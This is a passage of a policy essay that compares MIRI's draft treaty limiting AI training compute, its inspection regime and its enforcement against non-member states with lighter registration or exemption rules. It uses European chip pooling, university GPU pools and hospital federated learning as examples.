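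In *The Myth of AGI*, Mueller rejects this fear itself, attributing it to three related fallacies about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at almost any mental task. His institute also observes that humans have survived the wide spread of AI since a 2023 open letter called for a pause. That is weak evidence, since the warnings were mainly about systems more capable than today's.

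The two sides disagree less about narrow systems than about general-purpose models. MIRI's draft encourages research on particular applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling, and its technical body could exempt training for self-driving cars. For unfair lending or unsafe cars, Mueller's approach is cheaper than limiting hardware and more likely to work. But it offers no protection against a model that could do irreversible harm before anyone had regulated its use, so it is adequate only if he is right that such models are not a realistic danger.

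### Who would inspect, and what they would see

When governments rely on cloud providers, much of the information stays with companies that already have it. Heim and colleagues therefore designed their proposal around non-confidential records. MIRI's draft involves far more inspection, much of it by foreign governments.

| Subject of inspection | Who inspects | What they could see | Safeguards in the draft |
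|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs above 10²² FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors and the technical body | Code, training data and copies of the model | Supervised and logged access to data; inspectors may not take data or storage devices away |
| Declared facilities | Inspectors on site, with cameras and sensors | Power use, heat, network traffic and declared jobs | Less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites |
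| AI researchers | US and Chinese officials, coordinated by the technical body | Interviews and employment status, with auditors inside some organisations | The researcher's own government may oversee interviews |
| Suspected sites | A team approved by both the accusing and the inspected government | The site, and people and vehicles leaving it | At most 20 inspections a year in each country |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that training data can include health records, banking data and trade secrets. They defend continuous inspection by citing US practice, where the nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant and slaughterhouses may not operate without a government inspector present. However, neither kind of inspector routinely works with other people's private data.

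The number of researchers governments monitored would depend on how broadly they defined the group. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, while about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. Tracking the careers of 5,000 people in a sensitive field has some precedent in programmes for former Soviet weapons scientists. Tracking 70,000 would be much more intrusive. Pooled projects would also make the group harder to define, since someone who lends a graphics card to a network need not be a researcher.

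Sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, would get lighter treatment. Governments may not sign without it, but it gives the most privacy to some of the most powerful organisations. The drafters admit that other participants might find this unfair.

### Concentrated power

Under the draft, the technical body would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so its confidentiality rules would protect a laboratory in India or France from everyone except those two governments. The two countries would also be the only initial members of the council that approves challenge inspections. Because the council decides by consensus, either could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would still have its intelligence services, but challenge inspections would be least dependable in the two countries with the most chips.

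Moving small clusters into large facilities could also strengthen the companies that run those facilities. *Netherlands*, a study by the freedom of expression organisation ARTICLE 19, reports that when internet governance bodies moved to the largest clouds, decisions about computing, prices and availability passed to the cloud company, and experienced engineers left or lost influence. The comparison is loose because internet bodies are not AI laboratories, but a university that had to move its chips into someone else's building would depend on the owner in similar ways.

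Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and the tracking of researchers for authoritarian purposes. They argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made, with little public oversight. To reduce the risk of misuse, they suggest shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

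How persuasive this is depends on how likely superintelligence seems. Someone who expects it within a decade may consider inspectors' access to data centres a minor burden, while someone who thinks it remote is being asked to accept real surveillance in exchange for protection from a hypothetical dictator. The safeguards also favour governments over individuals. Researchers may ask the technical body to change what counts as restricted research, but only governments can use the draft's dispute procedure, so a company or researcher with a complaint would have to persuade their own government to raise it.

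### Pooling Europe's chips

The clearest case of a useful project that a ban could stop comes from the research institute RAND. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, reviewed the literature, consulted experts and estimated Europe's needs for chips and power. They asked whether distributed training could help Europe build leading AI models, and identified three bottlenecks:

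- **Power:** grid connections are slow, and no single site has enough electricity.
- **Compute:** Europe has few AI chips, scattered among many clusters.
- **Politics:** member states find it hard to agree on where to build.

They found that distributed training would help substantially with power. Utilities are more willing to supply several smaller sites than one enormous one, and developers can apply for connections in several countries at once. It would also help with politics, because more countries would get a data centre and its benefits. It could combine clusters that are too small on their own, though it would not add any chips.

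Andersson Lipcsey and Negele estimate that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity at the start of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. They expect about 3.2 million in Europe and at least 19.4 million in the United States by 2030, which would shrink the American lead from about 11-fold to 6-fold. Their 2026 totals are far below Epoch AI's worldwide figure of 15.7 million and probably leave out a lot of hardware, so the ratio is more useful than the totals.

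Even the 123,000 H100s in the low European figure would perform 10²⁶ operations in 24 days at 40 per cent utilisation, if every chip were available and pooling caused no losses.

Recent US policy has made pooling computing power more attractive in Europe. According to The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026), the US government ordered Anthropic in June to cut off non-Americans from its two most capable models, days after their release. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that reserving access for "trusted partners" would increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized powers pool their chips, talent and data to build competitive models.

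Pooling is less certain to give Europe what it wants. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele themselves name lack of capital as the main cause of Europe's weakness. The think tank interface also doubts that a shortage of computing explains why Europe has fallen behind. It describes EU plans for five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each, which would give each one nearly as much capacity as RAND counted in all of Europe. The Future Society leaves open whether more European computing would speed up AI progress overall, and the risks with it.

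A rule that only required registration would burden the RAND plan very little, since its sites would be large and publicly known, and a public body or company would coordinate them. MIRI's draft would end the plan, but mainly by banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold Europe's pooled chips could reach in under six hours.

### University pools and private data

Small scientific projects would lose more from the cap itself. CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026) describes a project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the Morgridge Institute for Research that trains AI models on spare GPU time. Software called HTCondor sends small pieces of the work to idle machines, and the team has used machines at 13 sites across the United States. The researchers want to close what they call a "compute divide" between scientists with and without access to a supercomputer.

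CHTC says the models lost no quality but gives no model sizes or test results, so it is hard to tell how far the method could scale. Under MIRI's joint-work test, the project would form a covered cluster if each of the 13 sites lent it two H100s, because the total of 26 would exceed the limit of 16. The law would then require those chips to be in declared facilities, even if the model was too small to need approval.

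Pooling can also let developers use data that its owners will not hand over. Kryś and colleagues mention private conversations, car telemetry and security camera recordings. In federated learning, each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model, much as the workers in DiLoCo do. The records never leave the owner, although the changes can still reveal something about the data. Kryś and colleagues add that countries could cooperate on a model without sending data across borders. AI World suggests that legal limits on moving data could make federated learning necessary for a large European model.

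Suppose 20 hospitals, each with one H100, jointly train a model of 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of medical text. By the six-operations rule, this takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a seventeenth of MIRI's monitoring threshold, so nobody would have to approve the run. But the 20 chips would exceed the cap. If the hospitals moved them to a declared facility, they would have to send patient records there too, which they were trying to avoid. Each hospital could instead become a declared facility, but the draft also tells governments not to keep chips in more places than inspectors can monitor.

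### A counterweight to large companies

Supporters of decentralised AI hope it will keep a few companies from controlling the technology. Companies owned 80 per cent of the computing power of AI supercomputers in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019, according to Epoch AI figures in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Kryś and colleagues write that cheap, collectively owned models could protect individuals and countries from losing economic and political power.

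Competition from decentralised training is so far mostly a hope, because its runs are still far smaller than those of the leading companies. People who want an alternative to those companies today mostly use models that other companies have published. A ban on pooling computing power would therefore remove a possible future competitor more than an existing one.

The effect of a pooling limit on competition would depend on what else the law restricted. MIRI's draft would stop both Google and a volunteer network from training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A law that restricted pooling among separate owners but let each company build a data centre of any size would protect the biggest companies from competition.

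### What an exemption or registration could save

Whether a pool could survive a cap depends largely on whether someone coordinates it and whether the chips may stay where they are.

| Pool | Would registration work? | Would an exemption work? |
|---|---|---|
| Linked European data centres | Yes, if the law permits large models | No, it would defeat a ban on large models |
| University pool | Yes, if the coordinator reports the hardware and computing used | Yes, below a total amount of computing |
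| Hospitals with private data | Yes, if the chips may stay in the hospitals | Yes, if it covers the hardware as well as the training |
| Folding@home | Only for the project as a whole | Yes, for work that is not AI |
| Volunteers training a general model | Yes, while the project has an operator | Difficult, because this is the kind of pool the cap is meant to catch |
| Peer-to-peer network | No, because nobody can register it | No, because nobody can show that it qualifies |

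An exemption based on the amount of computing would be safer than one for universities or medicine, because anybody can claim a good purpose. It would still rely on honest records. Running continuously at 40 per cent utilisation, the 20 hospital chips could reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, so an inspector would need to see how much the hospitals had used them. Spot checks of the coordinator's logs might be enough for pools of this size.

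### States outside the rules

Registration fails if the coordinator moves to a country that doesn't require it. People elsewhere could still join over the internet, each using hardware below the cap. Their own governments could prosecute them, but would have to find them without the coordinator's records. A state outside the agreement could therefore host a pool while owning few of the chips in it.

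MIRI's draft tries to deal with non-member states mainly by restricting supply. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. Companies in those states could still rent chips in member countries, under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too. They hope that access to chips would persuade most countries to join. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, is a special case because many governments do not recognise it as a state. It already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the drafters suggest a similar arrangement here.

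Refusing new sales would not remove the chips a country already has. According to The Future Society, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. If all three joined an agreement, about 5 per cent of capacity would remain outside it. Based on Epoch AI's total, that would be nearly 800,000 H100-equivalents. Using 1 per cent of those chips, it could take about four days to reach the threshold for MIRI's general ban.

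If a country went ahead anyway, members could impose sanctions or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft would allow them to sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. Members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a state outside the agreement would have made no such promise and might retaliate. Force is also poorly suited to a pool, because an air strike can stop a run in one data centre but a pool may be spread over hundreds of homes and offices in several countries.

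The Internet Governance Project argues that even if other states could reliably detect a violation of limits on computing power, they could not force a large enough state to comply. Drawing on its own attempt to promote a neutral body for attributing cyberattacks, it adds that working out what to do is easier than getting rival states to commit to it. Chatham House reports that the Trump administration prefers deals with individual partners and finds a global pause on AI development unacceptable.

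Scher and colleagues agree that the political will is missing. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too. MIRI's drafters consider even one such exception unacceptable because they believe a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. A less ambitious agreement, such as one to report large training runs, could tolerate a few absent countries as long as the participating countries had most of the chips.
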